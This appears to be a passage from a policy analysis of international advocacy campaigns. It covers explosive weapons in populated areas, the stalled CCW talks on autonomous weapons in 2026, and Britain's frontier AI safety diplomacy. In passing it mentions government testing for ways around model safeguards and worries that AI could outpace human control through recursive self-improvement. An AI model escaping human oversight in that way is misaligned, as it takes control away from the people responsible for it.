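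The tobacco and alcohol campaigns also affected each other. WHO's leaders were busy with the tobacco treaty until 2003, so alcohol had to wait. Casswell (2017), in *Global Alcohol Harm Network*, argues that alcohol companies learned from the tobacco industry's defeat and became very good at defining the problem to suit themselves. A matched comparison uses one case to estimate what would have happened in the other under different conditions, and that estimate is biased if the tobacco campaign's success contributed to the alcohol campaign's poor results.

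Finally, the project chose its pairs because one problem in each had received more attention, and the researchers knew this when they rated the networks. That knowledge could have led them to see successful networks as cohesive and unsuccessful ones as divided. The design also can't show how often a broad and united coalition fails. Shiffman suggests adding hard cases, such as efforts to liberalize abortion laws, where nobody would expect a network to have much influence.

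### What human security organizations look for

Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, studied an earlier stage, when leading organizations decide which issues deserve a campaign. Human security is a loose label for work on the safety of people rather than states, and covers arms control, human rights, development and humanitarian aid. The researchers held focus groups with about forty senior people from organizations central to this field. They asked what makes an issue succeed or fail, had participants judge specific candidate issues, and coded the transcripts by the kind of reason given.

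Participants' reasons fell into five groups: the person or group promoting an issue, the organization that might adopt it, the broader political context, the attributes of the issue, and relations among the organizations in the network. When they judged specific candidate issues, they cited the last two far more consistently than the other three.

Relations between organizations matter because each watches the others when choosing issues. An organization may pass over an issue that seems to be another group's responsibility or that would embarrass a coalition partner. In Carpenter's earlier work on children born of wartime rape, for example, child protection groups tended to leave the subject to specialists in sexual violence, whose main concern was the mothers. Bob's account of gatekeepers stresses how well a claim fits one organization, whereas this explanation stresses the ties between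 organizations. Carpenter and colleagues add that these ties affect how people see an issue's attributes. An issue can look hopeless only because no respected organization has taken it up, so a coder who files "it can't be solved" under issue attributes may be recording an effect of the network.

These beliefs are better evidence than most opinions about causes, because the people who hold them make the decisions. But people often misjudge their own reasons, and some reasons are more respectable than others. A manager can more comfortably tell colleagues that a problem lacks a clear solution than that a donor would dislike it. Participants also hear one another, so ten people making the same point in one discussion are not ten independent observations.

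How often practitioners give a reason also doesn't measure its importance. At any given time, much of the political context is the same for every candidate issue. The end of the Cold War made room for many campaigns, but it would not have helped a manager in 1995 choose between landmines and small arms. Practitioners could therefore rarely mention politics when they compare issues, even if politics determined how many of their campaigns won. The study is good evidence that gatekeepers use issue attributes as a criterion, but it provides little evidence about sponsors, whose work mostly comes later.

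### Explosive weapons in towns and cities

The study counted the use of bombs, shells, rockets and missiles in populated areas among the neglected issues, but that label was already becoming outdated in 2014. Campaigners had formed the International Network on Explosive Weapons (INEW) in 2011, and governments adopted a political declaration on the subject in Dublin in November 2022.

By Keck and Sikkink's criteria, the use of explosive weapons in populated areas should never have been a neglected issue. Human Rights Watch's *Landmark Global Declaration on Explosive Weapons* (2022) calls these weapons the leading cause of civilian casualties in armed conflict. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *82 countries write history in Dublin by endorsing declaration*, civilians make up 90% of the people they kill or injure in populated areas. The causal chain is also about as short as for any weapon,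 because the shells an army fires into a street directly kill people there.

The weak attribute was tractability. Most armies could give up landmines and cluster munitions, which are single types of weapon, but artillery and aircraft bombs are the main equipment of nearly every army, and the law of war permits their use in cities under some conditions. Campaigners could not realistically ask for a ban, and a rule about when and where to fire is harder to explain and check.

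INEW and the Red Cross campaigned for years before any government led negotiations on a text. Ireland, which had chaired the final talks on cluster munitions in 2008, then took charge. According to the Explosive Weapons Monitor's country profile *Ireland*, it hosted the consultations from 2019 to 2022 and wrote each draft after hearing others' views. Reaching Critical Will's *Process for a political declaration on the use of explosive weapons* records online talks in March 2021, a long delay during the pandemic, and meetings in Geneva in April and June 2022. States agreed on the text on 17 June. *States agree to final text of political declaration* (Varella 2022) lists 26 that supported it or planned to endorse it. By the Dublin conference on 18 November, it had 82 endorsements, or 83 according to *EWIPA Dublin Conference 2022*, from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs.

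The order of events favors the sponsor as an explanation for adoption. The injuries were as terrible before 2019 as after, and the campaign already existed, but a text appeared only once a government was willing to write one. However, Russia was bombing Ukrainian cities during the last months of the talks, which must have made it harder for European governments to withhold their endorsement. The war came too late to explain why the talks began, but it may explain some of the endorsements.

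The declaration is not legally binding. Its central promise concerns "restricting or refraining from" the use of explosive weapons when it may be expected to harm civilians, according to an Irish government statement on ReliefWeb (2022). A government can say that it already restricts its forces and continue as before. Human Rights Watch's subtitle describes a pledge to avoid such use, which is stronger than "restricting" it. As a champion, Ireland convened other states, recruited more of them and worked outside the consensus bodies, but it did not obtain a limit specific enough to show when a state had broken it. Endorsing the declaration also required little of Ireland, since its forces do not bomb cities.

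The weak wording brought in states that stay out of the disarmament treaties. Arms Control Today reports that the endorsers included 24 of NATO's then 30 members, among them the United States. Ireland's sponsorship therefore only partly made up for an awkward remedy. It turned a neglected issue into an agreed text, but left each army to judge the hardest question, which attacks it must give up. Russia, whose bombardment of Ukraine was in the news as delegates met, did not endorse even this weak text.

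## Autonomous weapons: many sponsors in a consensus forum

Ireland got its declaration on explosive weapons by working outside the consensus bodies. The governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have stayed in one of those bodies, the CCW, where they have debated the subject since 2014. An organized campaign supports them and most of the world's governments vote with them, but at the CCW's review conference in November 2026 they again failed to get treaty negotiations started.

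The case helps to separate the state-champion and political-opportunity explanations, which are hard to tell apart in the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, because this cause has several sponsors but no forum where a majority can prevail. Issue-attribute theorists offer another explanation, that autonomous weapons are much harder to condemn than landmines.

### An old strategy for a new weapon

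The Stop Killer Robots campaign is a coalition of NGOs that began in April 2013, after Human Rights Watch took up the issue. Duck of Minerva predicted that Human Rights Watch would bring in many former partners from the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, and veterans of both did help shape the coalition's strategy. By 2020 the coalition had 160 member organizations in 66 countries.

In 2021 the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that the campaign had copied too much from these earlier successes. After comparing it with the efforts against landmines and blinding lasers, they criticized its argument and the kind of treaty it wanted, but found little wrong with its lobbying, expert advice or coalition building.

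Landmine campaigners had argued that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, and Stop Killer Robots made much the same argument about software. But software, unlike a mine, might eventually be able to make that distinction, and the objection would then lose its force. The campaign also wanted to ban a category of weapon, although autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and that operators can use for part of a mission. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. Autonomous weapons also cause no characteristic injury. Landmines tear off limbs and lasers blind, but a missile does the same damage whether a person or a program selected the target. Rosert and Sauer thought the phrase "killer robots" attracted attention but sounded like science fiction, which helped opponents to call the talks premature.

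They advised campaigners to argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, since that objection holds however good the software becomes. They also preferred a legal duty to keep weapons under human control over a ban on a type of weapon. They wanted campaigners to press for majority voting inside the CCW, and thought it was too early to leave the CCW. Only 30 CCW members then supported a ban, no champion had appeared, and Norway and Canada had been fairly quiet. A new forum would need a critical mass of about a third of the world's states, including some influential ones.

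Campaigners and friendly governments have since moved toward the first two recommendations. Stop Killer Robots, which published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, calls on its website for law "to ensure human control over force" and warns of "digital dehumanisation". The working draft in Geneva has called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. Support also grew well beyond a third of the world's states, but the CCW still did not agree to negotiate a treaty. A badly chosen argument may have slowed the campaign's recruiting, but it can't explain why the governments that did join were unable to get what they asked for.

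The weapons have also become less hypothetical. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) cites press reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. But experts cited by Al-Monitor (2026) in August knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people. *Killerroboter* (2026), an account of the Geneva conference in the Swiss newspaper WOZ, reports that the United States used AI to choose about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran. One was a girls' school in Minab, where more than 168 people died, most of them children.

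Keck and Sikkink's theory would predict great sympathy for these victims, but it is unclear who or what was at fault. Software that proposes a target is not an autonomous weapon if an officer then decides to strike, and the American military has not published its investigation. Issue-attribute theorists can therefore argue that the campaign still lacks a clear case of an autonomous weapon killing innocent people. If the CCW still did nothing after such a case, that would be stronger evidence against the theory.

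### Support before the conference

The 2023 meeting of CCW members told a group of government experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a "rolling text" from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that this text was good enough to start negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

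In September 2026 the experts agreed that the rules should cover systems that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. To reach agreement, they accepted a weaker text. Løvold reports that American and Russian representatives deleted or diluted widely supported provisions, which one person familiar with the talks called "death by a thousand paper cuts". A state can do this without casting a veto because the other states know it could cast one.

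Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then submitted a joint proposal for the review conference. It would have given the experts 25 days in 2027 to negotiate a protocol, a binding treaty attached to the CCW, and required a draft that year. Four of the seven governments had belonged to the core group behind the cluster munitions treaty, so inexperience was not the problem. Peru, another member of that group, supplied the ambassador who chaired the talks on the mandate, Elmer Schialer.

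On 29 October the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, voted on the issue. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports 163 votes in favor, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted no. The resolution asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" but did not specify that the instrument be binding.

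Several other counts of support are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| What the states supported | Number |
|---|---|
| Negotiations in the CCW on "an instrument" (First Committee vote) | 163 |
| A new treaty on autonomous weapons | 130 |
| A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one (review conference) | 98 |
| Negotiations based on the experts' text | More than 70 |
| A one-year deadline for negotiations | About 12 |

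The numbers fall as the demand becomes more specific or the setting narrower. Part of the drop is due to forum size, since the General Assembly has 193 members and the CCW has 128. In its headline, the campaign counts 98 states that support a binding instrument, but Jurist, a legal news site, describes the same count as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

Even so, the 98 states were a large majority. If all of them belonged to the CCW and every member voted, they would have had 12 votes more than the 86 needed for two-thirds. When the CCW review ended in 1996, slightly under half of the states present supported a landmine ban, and only 26 states backed negotiations on cluster munitions in 2006. Action on autonomous weapons thus had more support inside the CCW than action on either of the weapons that governments went on to ban elsewhere. However, the step these states supported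 was less demanding, because the seven-state proposal named no specific prohibition and a government could back it without giving up any weapon.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. On the first day Russia demanded a change to the rules of procedure that would stop observers such as the European Union from speaking. From Tuesday, delegates therefore discussed autonomous weapons in informal sessions closed to the public.

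*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of these sessions. Løvold plainly wants a treaty, and some of his account relies on secondhand reports of closed meetings, but he records the successive drafts closely enough to show when each concession came. Delegates began with a proposal that Schialer had circulated on 23 October, which allowed 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028.

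| Stage | What the experts would have to do |
|---|---|
| Schialer's proposal | Negotiate a treaty and complete a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or else an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument presumed to be one, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
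| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The alternative that appeared on Thursday, "consider and formulate", was the wording of the 2023 mandate. Accepting it would have kept the experts doing what they had done for three years. On Friday, delegates said quietly that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

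By 2:00 the pro-treaty states had given up "protocol", the only word that committed anyone to binding rules. An "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines, which Washington and Moscow had said they preferred. This was a bigger concession than the later loss of "negotiate", which ends Løvold's story under a headline emphasizing the Russian and American blockade. Russia got rid of "prohibitions and restrictions" as well as "negotiate". The verb that replaced "negotiate" need not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the committee finished in 2024.

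The mandate gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument by consensus. This is a small advance on 2023, when their task was to formulate elements of an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether to make the instrument a binding protocol. But the United States and Russia can each block the text when the experts finish it and again when states decide its legal status.

### Half a loaf

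The United States argued for voluntary norms and against an immediate treaty. Russia contended that existing humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons. In an earlier paper, Russia had also asked the experts to balance humanitarian concerns against the defense interests of states. Most other governments replied that the law's drafters did not have automated targeting in mind.

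Either objection would have been enough to block agreement under the consensus rule, so Russia's conduct in the last hours does not explain the result. Even if Moscow had accepted the 2:00 text, states would still have lacked a mandate for a treaty.

Switzerland presided over the conference and defended the outcome. Its foreign ministry, quoted in Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), called it a significant step forward and evidence that progress remained possible despite geopolitical tensions. The ministry acknowledged that most states had wanted a mandate for a binding instrument and that the consensus rule had prevented this. It also accepted that the main work was still to come.

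The Swiss had aimed at something like this from the start. At a reception on the first evening, Reto Wollenmann, the Swiss foreign ministry's senior adviser on AI, showed a Peruvian colleague a paragraph that would have prepared the way for negotiations and let states decide later whether the agreement would be legally or only politically binding. The final text followed this plan but dropped the reference to negotiations. Wollenmann told WOZ that the CCW was one of the last forums on humanitarian law in which the United States, China and Russia still worked together, and that this was very valuable in itself.

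Critics doubted that cooperation was worth much without an agreed limit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, objected that armies were already using autonomous technology and that delay put civilians at risk. The campaign also called the result the lowest common denominator, according to the news summary in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called it "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years".

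In October, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that left the outcome open or did not aim at a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". The November mandate fails on both counts. The consensus rule gives pro-treaty states a veto too, but none used it. Supporters of a cluster munitions ban considered using their veto in 2006 and also held back. They lost little by holding back, because Norway had a separate process ready. In 2026 a veto could have left the experts without a mandate and the sponsors with nowhere else to negotiate.

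### Why stay?

Landmine campaigners and their allies left the CCW after one failed review conference, as did the opponents of cluster munitions. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have now been through three, in 2016, 2021 and 2026.

Carpenter tried to explain the campaigners' patience after the second of these, in *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* (World Politics Review). She argued that they had never expected to persuade the states with a veto. They came to the CCW, where diplomats who work on inhumane weapons gather, because they needed to recruit allies and find a government willing to lead. The pandemic then cut them off from the corridors and receptions where much of this work happens. They also made slower progress because the harms were speculative and they disagreed about what exactly was wrong with the weapons.

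She predicted that governments would not wait another five years to meet about a treaty, and that the next meeting would not be in Geneva. She was half right. In 2023, according to an ICRC statement, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states issued a communiqué in Costa Rica calling for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument. The Netherlands and South Korea convened a summit on military AI in The Hague that February, and Luxembourg held a conference in April. None of these meetings became a treaty process, and governments took the main decision in Geneva five years later.

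The organizations best placed to urge states to negotiate outside the CCW also continued to favor it. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked for a treaty by 2026 (UN News, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*). The chair of the Geneva talks, In den Bosch, said in March 2026 that governments would realistically miss that date. But when Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in August, they described the review conference as "the clearest path available" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). In a June 2026 paper, the ICRC (2026) likewise asked states to use the conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol.

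There were reasonable grounds to agree with them. The United States and Russia probably want autonomous weapons much more than they wanted landmines, so a treaty without those two countries would leave out much of the danger. Five European states had just left the landmine treaty because of Russia, which probably made their neighbors less willing to renounce another weapon that Russia might use.

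The CCW's slow progress may also have kept its critics in the forum. In 1996 and 2006, supporters of a ban plainly lost there, which gave them a reason to leave. On autonomous weapons, the CCW has advanced in small steps: informal meetings in 2014, a formal expert group in 2016, work on elements of an instrument in 2023, and now work on a whole instrument. A government that proposes to leave must persuade others to abandon a process that has just moved forward. The new mandate could therefore keep the sponsors in Geneva until the end of 2028.

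None of the seven governments does especially well on the six-part test of a state champion. Their proposal names no specific limit. They have convened and recruited other states, as when Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Mexico joined Nigeria and the Philippines in sponsoring a ministerial forum in New York in September. But that forum, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), served mainly to call for negotiations in the CCW. The seven have not taken the demand to a forum where it could pass, and they gave up the word "protocol" when great powers objected. They may have had no better choice that night. Still, because the case tests forum choice against a group of partial sponsors, it is weaker evidence against the importance of a full champion.

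Having many sponsors may even be part of the difficulty. Hosting a treaty process takes money and uses up goodwill in Washington, so each of the seven can reasonably hope that another will do it. Canada and Norway each decided alone to host one and looked for partners afterwards.

### After 21 November

Belgium warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW. Løvold concluded on the day the conference ended that states serious about the danger would have to act elsewhere. In the two weeks since, no government appears to have announced a stand-alone process or a plan to negotiate through the General Assembly. On 24 November Spoljaric took her appeal for human control of weapons to the Security Council (ICRC, 2026), but she was speaking in an open debate, and the United States and Russia can also block action there with their vetoes.

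Two weeks is too short a time to conclude much. Lloyd Axworthy issued his invitation five months after the CCW's landmine review ended, but Norway announced its conference on the last day of the 2006 review because it had planned for the review's failure. If any of the seven had made similar plans, the morning of 21 November would have been an obvious time to announce them.

Moving the talks from the CCW to the General Assembly would come close to an experiment, since the forum would change while the weapons stayed the same. The First Committee vote suggests that the General Assembly could authorize negotiations without the consent of the United States and Russia, though some of the 163 governments might refuse to bypass the CCW.

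If a stand-alone process opened instead and about a hundred states adopted clear prohibitions within two or three years, that would be strong evidence for forum choice, because many of the same governments had failed to get even a mandate in Geneva. It would also favor the state-champion explanation if one government had organized and paid for the process. The evidence would support issue-attribute theory if the talks opened without a veto and still broke down because states could not agree which weapons to forbid. Rosert and Sauer's analysis gives good reason to expect such disagreement, because delegates would have to separate forbidden from permitted uses of a function that appears in many kinds of weapon.

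If nobody convenes a process, the result will be harder to interpret. Supporters of the state-champion explanation would say that a majority is useless without a government to lead it. Supporters of the political-opportunity explanation would answer that no government wants to use its influence on an issue with so few identifiable victims.

The CCW could also adopt a binding protocol in 2028, though that would be a surprise. A treaty reached by consensus, with American and Russian agreement, would be strong evidence against the view that the forum has been the obstacle. Issue-attribute theorists would have the better explanation if an autonomous weapon had by then killed many civilians and nobody could blame a human operator. If governments wrote a treaty outside the CCW after such a massacre, the two theories would be as hard to tell apart as they were after the war in Lebanon.

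## The United Kingdom as convener on frontier AI safety

A treaty on autonomous weapons would limit what armies do with AI but leave companies free to build more capable models. The United Kingdom was the first government to build a diplomatic role around the dangers of those models. In 2023 it hosted the first summit on frontier AI and set up a state institute to test the most capable systems. It became more cautious in 2025, and since September 2026 it has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when it leads the G20 in 2027. It has never asked other governments to cap, pause or forbid anything in particular.

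### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, about a week after hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction. In a speech that October, he argued that governments should get involved for two main reasons: the companies building the models were the only ones testing them and should not be left to judge their own work, and only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

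Sunak also wanted Britain to lead. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance*, published on the day of the speech, describes the summit as an attempt to lead internationally. It correctly predicted that the summit would not produce a new regulatory framework. Sunak did not yet want one, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. His government's March 2023 white paper, which GovAI and Demos (2024) list among the milestones of British AI policy, was subtitled "A Pro-innovation Approach".

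The summit took place on 1 and 2 November. Vice President Kamala Harris attended for the United States and a vice minister of science and technology for China. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also attended. Some members of Sunak's party objected to inviting China, but he answered that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. It recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models and gave their developers a particularly strong responsibility for making them safe, including by testing them. According to the chair's statement from the UK government, participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. They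 disagreed about which risks to put first, and some thought that effects on democracy, human rights and equality might be just as urgent.

In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments promised to study these risks together, develop policies suited to each country and meet again. They set no ceiling on computing power or capability, no conditions for releasing a model and no date for a treaty. The Oslo Declaration on cluster munitions was also vague, but it committed states to conclude a treaty with prohibitions by the end of the following year.

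The United States and China could sign because the text required nothing of them. Getting both to acknowledge in writing that the technology might cause a catastrophe was still an achievement. China and Russia had not acknowledged even a humanitarian problem with cluster munitions after years of documented injuries. With AI, governments acknowledged a danger that had no victims, which counts against issue-attribute theory as an account of how issues reach agendas.

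British diplomacy came closest to securing a limit on frontier AI in May 2024, at a second summit, which Britain hosted jointly with South Korea in Seoul. Sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company would set its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them, and no government could enforce the promise.

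### The institute as a diplomatic asset

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute a week before the Bletchley summit. It grew out of a government taskforce with an initial budget of £100 million, and hired researchers who could otherwise have worked for AI companies. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also look for ways around a model's safeguards. Several companies have let them test models before release.

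The AI Safety Institute gave Britain its own source of information about frontier AI, which most governments lacked. A foreign ministry that relies on a company's account of its own product cannot easily contradict the company. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* lists this imbalance of information among the obstacles to regulating frontier AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the AI Safety Institute "an incredible national asset" in the Tony Blair Institute's *Leading AI Figures Share Recommendations Ahead of AI Bill*. The United States announced its own institute during the summit, and other governments followed. Britain also paid for an international scientific report on AI risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which gave the participating governments a shared account of the evidence.

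Norway's test range played a similar part in the cluster munitions talks. But Norway owned the shells it tested, whereas the British institute depends on companies for access, which no British law requires them to give. A company that disliked the institute's findings could reduce that access, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful.

The institute is also poorly suited to sponsoring a campaign because it tests models without saying which ones nobody should build. Evidence like Norway's supports a campaign once somebody has proposed a rule, but Britain has never proposed such a rule to other governments.

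### Paris and the promised bill

The Labour Party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's legislative program, repeated the aim in weaker language. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the law would come within a year, so Labour was promising more regulation than Sunak had.

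The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, had a different tone from the first two. The French hosts emphasized investment and public benefit, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* concluded that the appetite for significant regulation appeared to have waned. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined.

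The British government said it declined to sign because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. It denied that it was following Washington, noting that it had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. The complaint had some substance, because the text contained little about the catastrophic risks named in the Bletchley Declaration. A committed sponsor might well refuse a weak text, but one would also expect it to propose a stronger one, and Britain did not.

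Three days later Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the interior ministry. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its research on catastrophic risks largely stayed the same. Later in 2025 the institute started a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The new name mainly changed how the work sounded in Washington, where the Trump administration distrusted the word "safety".

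The bill is better evidence of a retreat. Britain still has no law on frontier models, and press reports in early 2025 said that ministers were delaying the bill to avoid a clash with the new American administration. There were also real difficulties, which the Tony Blair Institute identified as disagreement about which risks mattered most, uncertainty about what future models could do, and doubts about enforcement. But these had been just as visible when Labour promised the bill.

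### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in July 2026. In September he told the UN General Assembly that AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that he offered Britain as an honest broker. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that in October the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

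Burnham gave a fuller answer on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of parliamentary committees question the prime minister. The AI Security Institute had written to him the day before. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the institute believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though this was "highly uncertain". It was especially concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, in which the institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

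Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for it:

1. People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

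The second and third guardrails are rules on transparency and testing, which fall outside the definition of limits on frontier AI. The other two could become limits if governments took them literally. Many developers, especially in China, publish models that anyone can download and modify, and no one can keep these models away from criminals. A strict version of the fourth guardrail would therefore forbid companies from releasing the most dangerous models openly.

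Together, the first guardrail and the institute's letter imply that companies should not build much more capable AI systems until there is reliable evidence that people could control them. The guardrail requires that people be able to control every AI system, and according to the letter, nobody yet has that evidence. Burnham did not draw this conclusion, but his government published both premises on the same day, which exposes it to the kind of entrapment that Petrova described in the case of cluster munitions. Critics can now ask how developing more capable models meets the standard that humans must always stay in control.

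To support the plan, Burnham offered other countries the institute's expertise, asked the institute to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The latest budget also added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defenses and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office does not say how much of this will go to testing models.

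Meanwhile, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have signed another set of voluntary promises, the ten "Dumfries House Principles". A private foundation drafted the principles, which followed a meeting that King Charles convened in Scotland.

Britain has kept some distance from other governments' efforts. It did not sign the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) when Norway and Finland launched it in September, and there is no public indication that it has joined since. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, links the two countries' AI institutes and promises to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other, but does not mention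 the call.

### The case for the G20, and against it

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of increasingly powerful AI. He adds that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

An AI safety treaty would need the great powers more than the landmine ban did. Canada could do without them because each country that joined the Ottawa treaty gave up its own mines, which made a difference on its territory. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all the most capable AI models. A treaty without those two countries would cover Google DeepMind's London laboratories and a few firms elsewhere, but it would hardly change the risk of losing control of AI. Both countries belong to the G20, whose leaders meet every year.

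The G20 also works by consensus, and its declarations are political promises rather than law. EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* reported in late October that the White House opposed global governance of AI. Russia is a member too. The host of a G20 summit can choose the main topic and write the first draft, but it can't outvote anybody. Judging by the negotiations on autonomous weapons, if a determined member dislikes a specific demand, the others will weaken the text until that member can accept it.

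Britain could instead start with governments that already agree. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain in October to help such countries cooperate. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, presents Burnham's plan as a "coalition of the willing" and describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and a very tight timetable. Such a coalition could agree on a text that specified a limit, then invite the United States and China to join. But neither would have to respond, so Britain would give up the main advantage of working through the G20.

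Britain could combine the two approaches, as the sponsors of the Arms Trade Treaty did. They had a finished text and a core group ready when consensus failed. Britain could spend 2027 drafting specific rules with a group of governments, offer them to the G20, and have another forum ready in case they fail there. Burnham has not announced a fallback forum. He has accepted that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, but has set no earlier deadline.

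### Britain and the test of championship

Bletchley and the Manchester Compact give two chances to apply the six-part test.

| Part of the test | Bletchley, 2023 | Manchester Compact, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Names a specific limit | No | No |
| Convenes states to work on it | Convened them on risks | Plans to, on guardrails |
| Recruits new supporters | For a warning, not a limit | Unknown |
| Chooses a forum where it can pass | No limit to pass | No, consensus forum |
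| Persists after a great power objects | Untested | Partly |
| Accepts the limit itself | No | No |

Most of the failures follow from the first, because a government cannot recruit others to a limit it has not named, or keep demanding one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been more specific than the prime minister. A headline in The Straits Times refers to his plan to put a "speed limit" on AI improving itself.

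Britain does much better as a champion of independent testing and transparency. It has convened states, recruited them, spent money and built an institution that others have copied. But it hasn't put even those rules into law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament. One argument for this order is that a country that regulates alone may drive companies away without making the world safer. But it also lets any G20 member that blocks a compact delay British law. Belgium, by contrast, outlawed both landmines and cluster munitions before there was a treaty on either.

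A domestic law would be a credible sign of Britain's commitment, because it would bind Google DeepMind, a leading developer and major British employer. It would also address a concern that Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, raised with Burnham at the committee. Byrne said that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would go along with the four principles. Burnham replied that some people in the laboratories had told him that governments needed to intervene. That is encouraging, but it gives inspectors no right to see any of the companies' evidence.

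### Why did British policy change?

British policy turned twice, toward caution in early 2025 and back toward leadership in late 2026. A good explanation should fit both turns.

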